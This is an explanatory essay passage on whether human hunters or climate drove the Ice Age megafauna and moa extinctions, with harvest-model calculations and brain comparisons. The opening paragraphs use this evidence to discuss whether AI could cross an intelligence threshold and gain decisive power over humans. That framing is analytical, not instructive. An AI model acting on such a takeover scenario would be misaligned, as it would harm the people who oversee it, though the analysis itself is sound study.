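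Some inconclusive evidence also suggests that power over other species grows gradually with intelligence instead of in a single step. *Brain expansion in early hominins predicts carnivore extinctions in East Africa* (Faurby, Silvestro and colleagues, 2020) found, from fossils of the past four million years, that large carnivores died out faster as the brains of hominins (humans and their extinct close relatives) grew. If hominins caused those losses, perhaps by driving predators off their kills, they were gaining power over other species long before *Homo sapiens*. But hominin brain size mostly increased over this period, so it would correlate with anything else that rose steadily, and the extinctions also correlated with changes in vegetation.

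### Is there another threshold above the human level?

The threshold reply defends the human case against gjm's objection, but it also makes that case less useful for predicting what happens above the human level. Only one surviving lineage has crossed the threshold, and Neanderthals and other extinct humans aren't independent cases because they inherited much of their ability from the same ancestors. The record therefore fits a second threshold just above the human level as well as it fits a plateau. One participant in the discussion writes, "We just don't know where the next 'threshold' is". gjm calls it an open question whether AI would cross another threshold, and has seen no reason to be, say, 90 percent confident that it would.

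Some participants think AI is the next such step because it is easy to copy, whereas a human expert takes 20 to 30 years to train and eventually dies. Another participant and the writer Magnus Vinding argue that the step cannot happen twice, because a species either accumulates culture or it doesn't, and AI could only do so faster. In the calculation above, a species that already loses nothing has no more to gain from better copying, but it can still gain from faster discovery. A large enough difference in speed might be as decisive as a difference in kind.

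In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that humans are probably close to the least intelligent species that could have started a technological civilisation, since they started one about as soon as they were able to. That seems right, so the human level is unlikely to be a natural ceiling on intelligence. But his argument leaves open how much power the extra intelligence would bring.

The scaling claim therefore fails as a general law about animals. It could still be true of creatures that already have technology, which is the version relevant to AI, since AI would have human technology from the start. So the fact that chimpanzees don't dominate leopards should not reassure anyone about AI.

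## Did Ice Age hunters wipe out the giant animals?

Chapman dates human power to the last few thousand years. Whether that is right depends partly on whether human hunters or a changing climate killed the mammoths, giant ground sloths and other giants of the Ice Age. Biologists call these animals *megafauna*, a term that usually covers species whose adults weigh more than about 44 kilograms, though some researchers set the threshold at 10 kilograms. Scholars have argued for more than two hundred years about what happened to them.

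### What disappeared, and when

*The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) lists 57 species of plant-eating land mammal from the past 129,000 years that weighed a tonne or more. Only 11 survived to AD 1000: three elephants, four rhinoceroses, two wild relatives of cattle, the common hippopotamus and the giraffe. Among the megafauna as a whole, about 101 of 150 genera (groups of closely related species) died out, according to *Collapse of the mammoth-steppe in central Yukon*.

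Some continents lost far more of their giant animals than others. In the table, the shares for Eurasia and North America come from *Large-scale mitogenomic analysis of the phylogeography of the Late Pleistocene cave bear*, and the other three come from a 2004 review by Anthony Barnosky and colleagues. The dates are all rough.

| Region | Large-mammal genera lost | When most disappeared | When *Homo sapiens* arrived |
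|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 18% | Spread over a very long period | Evolved there |
| Eurasia | 36% | 60,000 to 5,000 years ago, varying by region | By 45,000 years ago in the north, long after earlier human species |
| Australia and New Guinea | 88% | 60,000 to 40,000 years ago | 65,000 to 50,000 years ago |
| North America | 72% | 15,000 to 11,000 years ago | By 15,000 years ago, perhaps before 20,000 |
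| South America | 83% | 13,000 to 11,000 years ago, with some later survivors | By about 15,500 years ago |

Australia lost every land animal above 50 kilograms, including several short-faced kangaroos and giant relatives of the wombat. The Americas lost all their mammoths, mastodons, horses, giant ground sloths and sabre-toothed cats. Eurasia lost the woolly mammoth, the woolly rhinoceros and the giant deer. Even Africa lost an elephant species, a giant buffalo, a giant warthog and several antelopes.

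The arrival dates are the least certain part of the table. Fossil human footprints at White Sands in New Mexico may be 21,000 to 23,000 years old. *Anthropic cut marks in extinct megafauna bones from the Pampean region* reports butchery marks on extinct animals in Argentina from the coldest part of the last Ice Age, roughly 21,000 years ago. If either date is correct, people lived alongside the giant animals of the Americas for several thousand years before most of those animals died out.

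### The overkill hypothesis

In 1967, the American palaeoecologist Paul Martin turned an old suspicion about human hunters into a theory. His *overkill hypothesis* is that human hunting was the main cause of the megafauna extinctions of the last 50,000 years or so. In *The Discovery of America* (1973), Martin added a scenario in which hunters entered a continent whose animals had never learned to fear them. Food would have been so easy to get that the hunters' numbers grew rapidly, and they would have advanced in a dense front, taking about 350 years to get from Canada to the Gulf of Mexico and about a thousand to reach the tip of South America.

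Few researchers now defend that timetable, known as the "blitzkrieg" version. Svenning and colleagues mostly side with Martin but reject the blitzkrieg, partly because kill sites in South America span about 10,000 years. In the slower version still in contention, hunters only had to kill large animals slightly faster than the animals could breed, and keep doing so for long enough.

The main evidence that hunters wiped out the giant animals is timing. Most of Australia's giants disappeared more than 25,000 years before most of America's, in both cases after people arrived. Large animals also survived longer on islands that people reached later. The Antilles lost theirs about 4,000 years ago, Madagascar about 1,000 years ago and New Zealand about 600 years ago. Ground sloths survived in Cuba for thousands of years after they had disappeared from the mainland, although a change in world climate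 should have affected Cuba and Florida at about the same time.

The extinctions were also oddly selective. Very few mammals between 1 and 9 kilograms died out on the continents, and hardly any plants or sea creatures did. Earlier climate changes, by contrast, wiped out many of Europe's trees and many Atlantic molluscs but spared most of the big mammals. Hunting explains this difference fairly easily, since large animals breed slowly and one kill feeds many people.

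Most of the lineages that died out had survived similar climates before. For about a million years, ice sheets have advanced and retreated roughly every 100,000 years, and several earlier advances were as severe as the last. Elephants and their relatives lived in North America continuously for 16 million years, until people came. The last mastodons also seem to have had enough to eat. According to Svenning and colleagues, mastodon tusks show that the animals matured at younger and younger ages in the thousand years before they died out, whereas underfed animals mature late.

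*Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* (Sandom, Faurby and colleagues, 2014) compared extinctions across 229 countries and states, grouped by their human history. The groups were sub-Saharan Africa, where humans evolved; most of Eurasia, where earlier human species such as Neanderthals lived before *Homo sapiens*; and Australia and the Americas, where *Homo sapiens* was the first human species to arrive. This grouping accounted for 64 percent of the variation in the share of large species lost, while the best combination of temperature and rainfall changes accounted for 20 percent. No country in sub-Saharan Africa lost more than 13 percent of its large mammals, but Uruguay lost 78 percent. California lost 53 percent although its climate changed relatively little. Climate seemed to matter only in Eurasia.

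The 64 percent is weaker evidence than it sounds. The three categories are almost the same as three groups of continents, so anything else that sets Africa apart from South America would also count in favour of the human explanation. The 229 places are also far from independent, since a species that lived in fifty of them and then died out is counted fifty times. Sandom and colleagues adjusted for the similarity of neighbouring places and got much the same result, but six continents are still a small sample.

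Bergman, Pedersen and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna*, avoided the gaps in the fossil record by studying the DNA of large animals that survived. An animal inherits two copies of most of its DNA, one from each parent. The more the two copies differ in a stretch of DNA, the longer ago they last shared an ancestor. Two copies are more likely to share a recent ancestor in a small population, so the pattern of differences along one genome indicates roughly how many animals were breeding at different times in the past.

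They applied this method to 139 living species and found clear declines in 91 percent of them. In their model of the overall trend, populations shrank by about 3 percent between a million and 50,000 years ago, and by a further 89 percent since. If competitors had just died out, the survivors should have had more food and multiplied. The team also fitted a climate model to the period before 100,000 years ago. It predicted the following years well at first, but failed badly for the last 50,000. The best of the 32 models they compared used only the dates of human arrival.

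This is good evidence against climate as the sole cause, but the method's time windows here, about 25,000 years each, are far too wide to detect a sudden cold spell. A population that splits into isolated groups can also look like one that is shrinking, and the climate models used only average yearly temperature and rainfall. The American declines began before any known human arrival there, which is a problem for the human explanation. Bergman and colleagues suggest that either the climate was cooling or people came earlier than the accepted dates. These two analyses and the 2024 review share an author, the ecologist Jens-Christian Svenning, so they are not independent of one another.

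### Missing kill sites

Critics of overkill have long pointed to the shortage of kill sites. In *A requiem for North American overkill* (2003), the archaeologists Donald Grayson and David Meltzer reviewed 76 North American sites that other archaeologists had proposed as evidence of hunting. They accepted only 14, all of which contained mammoth or mastodon. There was no good evidence that people had hunted any of the more than thirty other genera that vanished.

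Supporters reply that bones left in the open usually rot, and that few archaeological sites of any kind survive from the period. Sandom and colleagues cite calculations that kill sites are no rarer than expected. This seems a fair defence, but it shows only that the missing sites don't count against the hypothesis, not that people hunted sloths or horses in large numbers.

Recent work on diet does give such a reason. In *Mammoth featured heavily in Western Clovis diet* (2024), Chatters, Potter and colleagues studied the only known Clovis skeleton, that of an 18-month-old boy from the Anzick site in Montana. The Clovis people lived in North America around 13,000 years ago and made distinctive stone spear points. The isotopes (heavier and lighter forms of an element) in a person's bones depend on the protein they eat, and a breastfed child's reflect what the mother ate. By comparing the boy's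 isotopes with those of local animals, Chatters and colleagues concluded that mammoth was the largest part of his mother's diet, followed by elk and then bison or camel, and that small mammals contributed almost nothing. ZME Science puts the mammoth share at more than 40 percent.

One mother's diet in Montana cannot represent a whole continent's. The isotopes also do not distinguish hunted meat from scavenged meat, though it is unlikely that anyone could get 40 percent of their food by scavenging mammoths. The South American evidence covers more people. Prates, Medina and Perez compared animal bones from 20 archaeological sites in Argentina, Chile and Uruguay in *Extinct megafauna dominated human subsistence in southern South America* (2025). Extinct megafauna made up more than 80 percent of the bones at 15 of the sites, according to Archaeology Magazine's *What Happened to South America's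 Megafauna?* (2025). The sites are between 13,000 and 11,600 years old, and Popular Archaeology's *Extinct South American megafauna were a staple in the diet* lists giant sloths, giant armadillos and horses among the prey.

This was a real change in the evidence. As recently as 2021, *Late Pleistocene South American megafaunal extinctions associated with rise of Fishtail points* treated the rarity of such finds as an unsolved problem and suggested that hunters had mostly killed guanacos, living wild relatives of the llama. A larger study from July 2026, covering 50 sites, also found that people concentrated on the largest animals, from Alaska to South America, according to McMaster University's *First Americans hunted largest game through Western Hemisphere, researchers find* (2026).

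The diet studies largely settle whether early Americans regularly hunted giant animals. They do not show that hunters killed animals faster than the herds could replace them, as overkill requires, since people can live off an animal for thousands of years without exterminating it.

### The case for climate

Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2021), in *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines*, used radiocarbon dates to estimate changes in animal and human populations. More dated bones from a given century suggest more animals, and more dates from archaeological sites suggest more people. They had 521 dated animals and 938 dates for human activity, and their method allowed for the error in each date. They found no sign that animals declined as people multiplied between 15,000 and 11,700 years ago. Instead, animal numbers fell when the climate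 got colder, as measured in Greenland ice. Most of the final declines came around or after the start of the Younger Dryas, a sudden return of cold that lasted from about 12,900 to 11,700 years ago.

Broughton and Weitzel (2018), in *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes*, had assembled the same data and analysed them with a simpler method. They linked three of the declines to hunting and five to climate, and concluded that the cause varied by species and region. Stewart and colleagues attribute the different result to the older method, which does not separate uncertainty about dates from real changes in population. They are probably right about the method, but a missing correlation is weak evidence against hunting when the population estimates rest on a few hundred dates from an entire continent. A small, stable population of hunters could also have gradually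 depleted slow-breeding animals, and Stewart and colleagues accept that a few hunters who targeted particular species might have had wide effects.

They also answer the argument from earlier ice ages. The Younger Dryas, they say, combined unusually strong seasons with rising carbon dioxide, which lowers the nitrogen content of plants, and in some regions the vegetation changed within a century. Mammoths and sloths would have coped with this worse than deer did. But abrupt cold spells have been common in ice ages for at least 1.5 million years, and these lineages survived the earlier ones. The explanation also doesn't account for the extinctions in Australia, where the giants died out tens of thousands of years before the Younger Dryas.

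The evidence also conflicts on the order of events. Some fungi grow on the dung of large plant-eaters, so fewer of their spores in lake mud means fewer animals. In eastern North America, the spores became scarce while the climate was still mild, before the Younger Dryas began. But bones dated by Stewart and colleagues suggest that mammoths and mastodons around the Great Lakes were increasing during the same mild period, so the two records cannot both be right about the region as a whole.

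In South America the two explanations are even harder to separate. According to the 2021 work on Fishtail points, a type of stone spearhead, people arrived about 15,500 years ago and megafauna kept increasing for roughly another 2,500 years. They then declined from about 12,900 years ago, as the new points spread. The first arrivals may have been too few, and their diet too varied, to do much harm. If so, a new weapon and a larger population would have caused the decline, rather than human arrival alone. But the Younger Dryas also began 12,900 years ago.

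The best case against overkill comes from the Arctic. Wang, Pedersen and colleagues (2021), in *Late Quaternary dynamics of Arctic biota from ancient environmental genomics*, searched 535 samples of frozen soil and lake mud from 74 sites for DNA that animals and plants had shed. They found mammoth DNA in Siberia from as late as 3,900 years ago and woolly rhinoceros DNA from 9,800 years ago. Where mammoths lived depended on the dry grassland they fed on, which lasted longest in northern Siberia, and hardly at all on the presence of people. Wang and colleagues, who include Meltzer, call overkill "highly improbable" as the cause of the Arctic extinctions.

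Joshua Miller and Carl Simpson objected that mammoth bones can lie on cold ground for thousands of years and release old DNA into younger mud. Wang, Prohaska and colleagues (2022) answer in *Reply to: When did mammoths go extinct?* that such bones would have spread DNA through successive layers across the animals' whole former range. They found mammoth DNA in only 23 of 192 samples from after the Ice Age, usually in distinct layers. The area where it appeared also shrank over time, and its genetic variety fell to a single lineage. Both declines are what we would expect of a species dying out, and the reply seems convincing.

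The mammoths' late survival rules out a blitzkrieg by hunters in Siberia, but it also makes climate harder to blame. They had already lived through the end of the Ice Age and several thousand warm years afterwards, in a region with very few people. Svenning and colleagues think a slow extinction is what we should expect where human numbers and technology grew slowly. In any case, the Arctic is a poor guide to the rest of the world, because nearly all of the 134 extinct land mammal species above 100 kilograms in their count lived in temperate or tropical places.

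### Australia and Africa

Australia's extinctions are hard for both sides to explain. *Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia* (Saltré and colleagues, 2016) analysed the ages of 659 fossils and found that the genera died out at roughly the same time, with no link to how dry or variable the climate had been over the past 120,000 years. *Humans rather than climate the primary cause of Pleistocene megafaunal extinction* (van der Kaars, Miller and colleagues, 2017) also attributes the extinctions mainly to people.

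But Saltré and colleagues put the extinctions about 13,500 years after people arrived, which makes the coincidence less striking. An extinction at a random moment in the last 120,000 years would have about a one in nine chance of falling within that gap. Excavations in northern Australia have since suggested that people arrived 65,000 years ago, which would widen the gap, though some researchers prefer a date nearer 50,000 years ago, which would narrow it.

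Australia also has no good kill site. For decades, one of the best candidates was the shin bone of an extinct short-faced kangaroo from Mammoth Cave in Western Australia. In 1980, the palaeontologist Michael Archer and two colleagues argued that a person had probably cut it while it was fresh. Archer has now reversed that conclusion. Archer, Akerman and colleagues (2025), in *Australia's First Peoples*, made a detailed X-ray scan of the bone and found nine long cracks that had opened as it dried. A short crack at the cut runs between two of the long ones and stops at each, so it must have formed after them. The bone was therefore already dry when someone cut it, probably to collect it as a fossil.

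The team reviewed three other claims. Marks on a tooth of the giant marsupial *Diprotodon* probably came from a quoll, a small carnivore. A *Diprotodon* bone from a rock shelter has no clear tool marks, and specialists still dispute whether some ancient eggshells belonged to a giant bird or a much smaller one. Archer and colleagues conclude that there is no hard evidence that people killed any of the extinct Australian giants, but say it may have happened. Few sites of that age survive, so the lack of evidence proves little. However, the Australian case for overkill now depends almost entirely on timing and on the weakness of the climate explanation.

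Africa looks like a counterexample to the overkill hypothesis, since people have hunted there longer than anywhere else and it still has elephants, rhinoceroses and hippos. Supporters reply that African animals evolved alongside human hunters and had time to adapt as the hunters slowly improved, whereas the hunters who reached America and Australia were already skilled.

This coevolution explanation is plausible but hard to test. Svenning and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what form the adaptation took, though animals that people hunt today tend to become smaller and breed faster. Alternatively, Africa may already have lost its most vulnerable species. The largest tortoises, which are too slow to escape hunters, disappeared first from Africa, then from mainland Eurasia, later from Australia and the Americas, and last from islands. Sandom and colleagues also mention that disease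 may have kept African human populations down. Africa may also have lost fewer species because its temperatures changed little, but South America lost far more despite a similar amount of climate change.

Coevolution can be tested even though it lets overkill explain both heavy and light losses, because it predicts that animals should fare worst where people arrived most recently. That prediction would have failed if most large animals on remote islands had survived human arrival, but most did not.

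### Where specialists stand

Most researchers now accept that humans contributed to the extinctions. They disagree about how much climate contributed, and the answer may differ between regions. Svenning and colleagues think climate contributed little anywhere. The archaeologist Ben Potter, who led the 2026 work on American diets, thinks hunting was a major factor and climate change made the animals more vulnerable to it, according to the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *First Americans hunted largest game through Western Hemisphere*. Stewart and colleagues think climate may have been the main cause in North America, and that hunters at most finished off herds that were already failing. *Smilodon sabertooth bite marks, new perspectives on prey-predator models*, from July 2026, still calls the South American evidence inconclusive.

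Human hunting was probably the main cause of the extinctions worldwide, because the spread of people fits the losses in Australia, the Americas and the islands where extinctions came later, while no change in climate fits all three. The case is weaker for any one continent, and weakest for the Arctic and Australia. If hunting was the main cause even in the Americas alone, people had decisive power over most of the large animals on two continents before they had farms, cities or writing. If it was also the main cause in Australia, that power is at least 40,000 years old, far older than Chapman allows.

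Large brains alone do not explain the timing of the extinctions. Neanderthals had brains about as big as ours, and they hunted mammoths too. *Stable isotopes reveal patterns of diet and mobility in the last Neandertals* reports that late Neanderthals and early modern humans in Belgium ate much the same animals, and that mammoth supplied most of the protein for people across much of Europe between 50,000 and 30,000 years ago. Yet Neanderthals and other early humans lived beside Eurasia's giants for hundreds of thousands of years without causing extinctions on a scale close to the later one, so the ability to kill a mammoth was not enough. Svenning and colleagues attribute the difference to the denser populations and more advanced culture of modern humans. Modern minds may also have differed in ways that brain size does not measure.

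## How could small bands of hunters destroy whole species?

Hunters can wipe out a species without killing many of its members in any one year, as long as they kill slightly faster than the animals breed. A standard equation from ecology makes this precise:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − hN

N is the number of animals, and dN/dt is the change in that number per year. K is the number the land can feed, r is the yearly growth rate when food is plentiful, and h is the share of animals that hunters kill each year. The first term is births minus natural deaths, which falls to zero as the population approaches K and food runs short. The second term is the number of animals hunters kill each year.

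If h is smaller than r, the population settles at K(1 − h/r). If h is larger, the population shrinks until it dies out. Suppose the land can feed 100,000 animals roughly the size of elephants, with a growth rate of 0.05, and hunters kill 6 percent of them a year. Half the animals are gone after about 15 years and nine-tenths after about 90. The decline then slows, and about 970 years pass from the start before only one animal is left. A real species would probably disappear sooner, since the last few animals might never find mates. Deer breed much faster. With a growth rate of 0.30 and the same kill rate, the population settles at 80 percent of K, or 80,000 animals.

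Small differences in hunting can therefore decide whether a species survives. If hunters killed 4 percent of the slow breeders instead of 6 percent, 20,000 animals would survive indefinitely. The hunters might not know whether they were killing too many, because after the first century the herds in the example shrink by at most 1.5 percent a year, which is hard to notice from one year to the next.

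In the equation, hunters kill the same share of the animals no matter how rare the animals become. In reality, scarce animals are harder to find, and hungry hunters may move away or starve. Much of the argument over computer simulations of overkill is about what happens when prey becomes scarce.

### What the simulations assume

Paul Martin and James Mosimann published an early simulation in 1975. In the simulation, as the geobiologist Elin Whitney-Smith describes it in *New World Pleistocene Extinctions, System Dynamics and Carrying Capacity*, people crossed North America in the dense front of Martin's blitzkrieg scenario, and the giant animals were gone within three years of people filling the continent. Critics objected that Martin and Mosimann had set the human population density, its growth rate and the number of kills too high, and the date of arrival too late. They also thought the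 idea of a front was too simple. In 1984, Whittington and Dyke dropped the front and lowered some of the numbers.

Whitney-Smith objects that both models fix the number of people the land can feed, even though the people are destroying part of their food supply. When Whitney-Smith let each kill slightly reduce that number, the human population stopped growing early enough for the herds to survive.

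Wolves that depend on one kind of prey decline when the prey does, which gives the prey time to recover. The same pattern would be a serious problem for overkill if people had lived on mammoths alone. But people can live on deer, fish and roots and still kill any mammoth they meet. Barnosky, Koch and colleagues, in *Assessing the Causes of Late Pleistocene Extinctions on the Continents*, call this a crucial idea, since other food can support enough hunters to finish off the slow breeders. The Clovis diet fits this idea reasonably well. Mammoth made up the largest share, followed by elk, which survived.

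John Alroy's 2001 simulation of North America included this other food as a general stock of plants and small game, alongside 41 species of large plant-eaters. Its hunters took whatever large animals they came across. The best run correctly predicted the fate of 34 of the 41 species, with a median time to extinction of 895 years. By the end there were about 28 people per 100 square kilometres, who got roughly 30 percent of their calories from large animals. Scientific American's *Humans Drove Mammoths and Other Megafauna to Extinction* gives the number of correct predictions as 32 of 41 under slow population growth and light hunting.

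Neither score is as impressive as it sounds. Since 30 of the 41 species did die out, guessing that all of them would die out would have scored 30. Barnosky and colleagues also point out that the animals in Alroy's model could not leave the ranges estimated from their fossils, while the people could go anywhere. At the time of their 2004 review, no one had shown that a realistic model could reproduce the survival of Africa's large animals.

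The Wilson Quarterly's *Who Killed the Woolly Mammoth?* reports another objection, from the biologists Ross MacPhee and Alex Greenwood, who asked why the extinctions stopped 10,000 years ago if hunters were so deadly. They suspected that people had brought a lethal virus. The harvest equation provides a simpler explanation. Once hunters have wiped out every species that breeds too slowly to withstand them, the rest survive at lower numbers. Extinctions also continued on islands that people reached later.

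A newer simulation shows how suddenly hunters could wipe out a species. Surovell (2026), in *Why it is easier to date Quaternary extinctions than human colonizations*, models 100,000 animals of about 700 kilograms, the size of an extinct North American camel, with a growth rate of 0.14. A hundred people arrive, their numbers grow by up to 1 percent a year towards a limit of 10,000, and each kills an average of 0.75 animals a year. The animals can replace at most 3,500 losses a year, when their population is at half its starting size. The hunters kill more than that once there are about 4,700 of them, some 450 years after they arrive. The last animal dies about 60 years later, in year 514.

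Surovell then tried 10,000 random combinations of settings, and the animals died out in 99.1 percent of them. The result is weak evidence that hunters caused the real extinctions, because Surovell was studying errors in dating and assumed overkill. The simulated people never go hungry when prey runs out, and they kill as many animals when prey is scarce as when it is common.

Surovell drew 30 dates from the simulated animal remains and 30 from the archaeological sites. In more than half of the runs, the animals appeared to have died out before people arrived, even though people had killed them. When there are few dates, an apparent gap between the last animals and the first people is therefore poor evidence against hunting.

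### Tame prey, lost predators and fire

Animals that have never met people often do not run away from them. This *prey naivety* raises h because hunters can kill more animals with the same effort. *Explaining the Pleistocene megafaunal extinctions* (Brook and Bowman) shows that simulation results depend heavily on how much naivety the modeller assumes. But some animals learn quickly. In 2001, Joel Berger and colleagues reported that moose that had lived without wolves for decades became wary within a generation, after returning wolves killed their calves. Naivety can therefore explain a rapid collapse better than a decline over thousands of years.

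Animals that were hard to find probably survived longer. According to Barnosky and colleagues, almost all the slow-breeding animals that survived in Australia, Eurasia, the Americas and Madagascar are active at night or live in trees, on mountains or in deep forest. Climate change alone does not easily explain this pattern. Africa is the exception, because large, slow-breeding animals survived there in open country.

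Size was a good defence before people came. Few predators can kill a healthy adult elephant, so elephant populations can survive despite breeding slowly. But size gave little protection against people with spears, and slow-breeding species struggled to replace the animals that hunters killed.

People may also have harmed the plant-eaters indirectly, by killing their predators. In *Theory Building with System Dynamics*, Whitney-Smith calls this "second-order predation". Without carnivores, plant-eaters become too numerous and ruin their own food supply, so people would not have had to kill most of the giants themselves. But the giants would then have gone hungry, and the tusks of the last American mastodons suggest that they had plenty to eat. The largest plant-eaters also had the fewest predators, so the loss of carnivores would have affected their numbers least.

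Fire works differently, by changing the land. Stewart and colleagues describe a version of overkill nicknamed "sitzkrieg", in which fire, broken-up habitat and disease add to the effects of hunting. In the equation, burning a forest lowers K for the animals that live in it. Lowering K does not make h larger than r, so fire alone would not drive a species extinct unless it destroyed nearly all the habitat. But it leaves a smaller population, which hunters or a few bad winters can wipe out.

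### The moa

The moa of New Zealand are the clearest case of people hunting large animals to extinction. These flightless birds weighed from less than 50 to more than 200 kilograms and bred slowly. The climate was fairly stable when people arrived, and Allentoft, Heller and colleagues (2014), in *Extinct New Zealand megafauna were not in decline before human colonization*, found that moa had not already been dying out.

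Researchers used to think the extinction of the moa took at least 500 years, according to the archaeologist Chris Jacomb in the Otago Daily Times article *Moa decline quicker than earlier thought*. Better radiocarbon dates have made that very unlikely, but specialists still disagree about when people arrived and when the last birds died.

Richard Holdaway and colleagues give the shortest estimate of how long people took to wipe out New Zealand's moa, at most 120 years. Science News' *Few humans were needed to wipe out New Zealand's moa* describes their 2014 work, which starts from a layer of ash from Mount Tarawera's 1314 eruption. The earliest signs of people lie just above the ash. Archaeology's *The Arrival of People Doomed New Zealand's Moa* (2014) reports that moa had disappeared from the lowlands of the South Island by 1400 and probably from everywhere by 1425.

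George Perry and colleagues put the settlers' arrival earlier and the moa's extinction slightly later. They dated the droppings of Pacific rats, which came with the settlers, and seeds the rats had gnawed. Landcare Research's *New study reveals timing for rapid and widespread extinction* (2014) gives their dates as the mid-thirteenth century for settlement and most likely 1440 to 1445 for the end of the moa. They think that hunters had made the birds critically endangered within 150 years, and that a few populations survived in remote mountains for another 50. Both teams think moa died out less than two centuries after people arrived, and much of their disagreement is about when the first settlers came and how long the last few birds survived.

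Very few people were involved. From the genes of living Māori, Holdaway's team estimated that about 400 people founded the population. They calculated its growth rate from that figure and the roughly 100,000 Māori alive in the mid-eighteenth century. Their calculation gave about 1,500 people at the height of moa hunting and fewer than 2,000 by 1400. That is about one person per 100 square kilometres, compared with 28 people at the end of Alroy's simulation.

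These figures depend on the assumed number of founders and their growth rate, but other estimates lead to the same conclusion. *Reconstructing colonization dynamics to establish how human activities transformed island biodiversity* (Tomlinson, Lomolino and colleagues, 2024) estimates that about 500 people arrived between 1233 and 1257 and that their numbers grew by 1 percent a year. That would give roughly 2,400 people by 1400 and 3,600 by 1440. Perry's team assumed only 100 founders and about 58,000 moa. At 1 percent growth, each person would have had to kill about five moa a year to eliminate them within 200 years.

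*Ecological dynamics of moa extinctions reveal convergent refugia*, a second paper from the Tomlinson group (Tomlinson, Lomolino and colleagues), simulates six moa species separately. The species declined in different ways, but the last birds of each probably lived in cold mountains that people seldom reached. These mountains were poor habitat for moa, which suggests that by then distance from people mattered more than habitat quality.

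New Zealand is an imperfect model for the Ice Age. The settlers had crops and ocean-going canoes, and they cleared forest with fire, so hunting was not the only cause. Animals also have fewer places to escape to on an island than on a continent. But the extinction of the moa counters one common objection to overkill, that Ice Age hunters were too few to exterminate anything.

### Before modern humans

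If a few people with simple tools could do this, earlier hominins might have done some of it too. The East African study that linked carnivore extinctions to hominin brain size also has evidence beyond that correlation. Faurby and colleagues studied 88 carnivore species, of which only nine still live in the region. Extinctions became more frequent among species above 21 kilograms but not among smaller ones, although a worsening climate should have harmed both. This fits their suggestion that hominins stole kills, since small carnivores eat their prey too quickly to lose much of it.

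The main difficulty is that forests shrank almost exactly as brains grew. Faurby and colleagues used where large carnivores live in Africa today to estimate that past changes in climate and forest should have left large carnivores' share of carnivore species nearly constant. They also found that in North America, which lost forest but had no hominins for most of that time, the share of large species rose slightly, from 34–37 percent to 42–43 percent.

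That makes forest loss a less likely cause, but it does not show that intelligence was responsible. In the model that fits best, the effect begins four million years ago, before the oldest known stone tools, when hominin brains were not much bigger than a chimpanzee's. Either hominins with such brains were already harming large carnivores, or brain size is only correlated with the actual cause. *Early Pleistocene faunivorous hominins were not kleptoparasitic* accepts that hominins played a part but argues that later ones competed by hunting for themselves. In 2018, Tyler Faith and colleagues found no evidence that early hominins caused the decline of Africa's largest plant-eaters.

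Felisa Smith and colleagues reported in 2018 that extinctions were hitting the largest mammals hardest about 125,000 years ago, before *Homo sapiens* had spread widely outside Africa. This pattern suggests that Neanderthals and other early humans had some effect, though the animals' size alone cannot show what killed them. Svenning and colleagues cite this work in calling the later losses unique in the past 66 million years, since earlier extinctions were not so concentrated among large land animals.

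Whatever that effect was, it seems to have been limited. Barnosky and colleagues suggest that early humans in Europe may have been too few to do more, but a small human population wiped out the moa, so low numbers are unlikely to be the whole explanation. European animals may also have had time to adapt to hunters, as Africa's perhaps did.

### Power without a plan

Hunters could exterminate a species without anyone wanting it to die out, even if all of them would have been better off keeping it. The economist Vernon Smith (1975), in *The primitive hunter culture, Pleistocene extinction, and the rise of agriculture*, points out that nobody owned the herds, so hunters had little reason to limit their kills. A band that spared a mammoth might simply leave it for the next band to kill.

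People in New Zealand were probably worse off after the extinctions. *Origin and timing of New Zealand's earliest domestic chickens* links the loss of large, easy prey to more warfare and the building of fortified villages. Researchers know little about what people thought as the animals disappeared, according to *Human Perceptions of Megafaunal Extinction Events Revealed by Linguistic Analysis*, which looks for clues in Māori ancestral sayings.

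A few hundred hunters could destroy a species, but no single band could have saved it, because the other bands would have had to stop hunting too. People could wipe out species long before they could manage wildlife on purpose. Chapman's claim that human power is only a few thousand years old is much more plausible if "power" means deliberate control than if it means the ability to destroy.

The extinctions are also poor evidence for the power of individual intelligence. Hunters needed spears, fire and a good knowledge of animals, and they learned most of this from other people. A clever person who grew up alone would have been little danger to a mammoth. But the hunters' culture was modest by later standards, with no writing, metal or government. If human power comes from culture, then a fairly small stock of shared skills was enough to exterminate some species.

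Small bands of hunters could destroy whole species partly because their prey bred and adapted slowly. In the equation, hunters wipe out their prey when h exceeds r, and better weapons or tactics can raise h within a few years. An animal can learn to run away, but its breeding rate, r, changes mainly through evolution. Holdaway's team estimates that the moa of the South Island had at most five generations between the arrival of people and extinction, too few to evolve a defence. The same hunters would have had much less power over an animal that bred as fast as a rabbit, or one that could change its methods as fast as they changed theirs.

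## How much more intelligent is one human than one ape?

An adult human has had decades of help from language, schooling and other people's inventions, so comparing one with an adult chimpanzee is a poor way to measure how much more intelligent humans are to begin with. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by comparing brains, or by testing apes against children too young to have absorbed much of their culture. Bostrom's explanation of human dominance begins with roughly this kind of gap in individual intelligence, which he calls a "modest advantage".

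### Brains and neurons

The average human brain has a volume of about 1,350 cubic centimetres, and the average chimpanzee brain a little under 400. But healthy human brains range from roughly 1,000 to 1,700, and their size is only weakly correlated with intelligence test scores. Many neuroscientists prefer to count neurons, the cells that carry the brain's signals.

The usual figure of 86 billion neurons in a human brain comes from the brains of four men. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculates that with so small a sample, the average could be anywhere between about 73 and 99 billion. The only other count Goriely found, of five elderly women, gives an average between 61 and 73 billion. The lightest of the women's brains had more neurons (72 billion) than the heaviest (63 billion). Roberto Lent, whose laboratory supplied the women's data, defended the usual figure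 in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025).

The total number of neurons may not matter much. African elephants have about 257 billion, roughly three times as many as people, but only 5.6 billion are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that handles most reasoning and planning. *The elephant brain in numbers* puts the chimpanzee cortex at about 8 billion neurons. *Cortical cell and neuron density estimates in one chimpanzee hemisphere* (Collins, Turner and colleagues, 2016) estimates 3.7 billion in half of one animal's cortex, based on counts at 742 places, or 7.4 billion for both halves. For humans, *The uniqueness of the human brain* cites three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion. People probably have about twice as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees, though the published figures give ratios from about 1.3 to 3.5.

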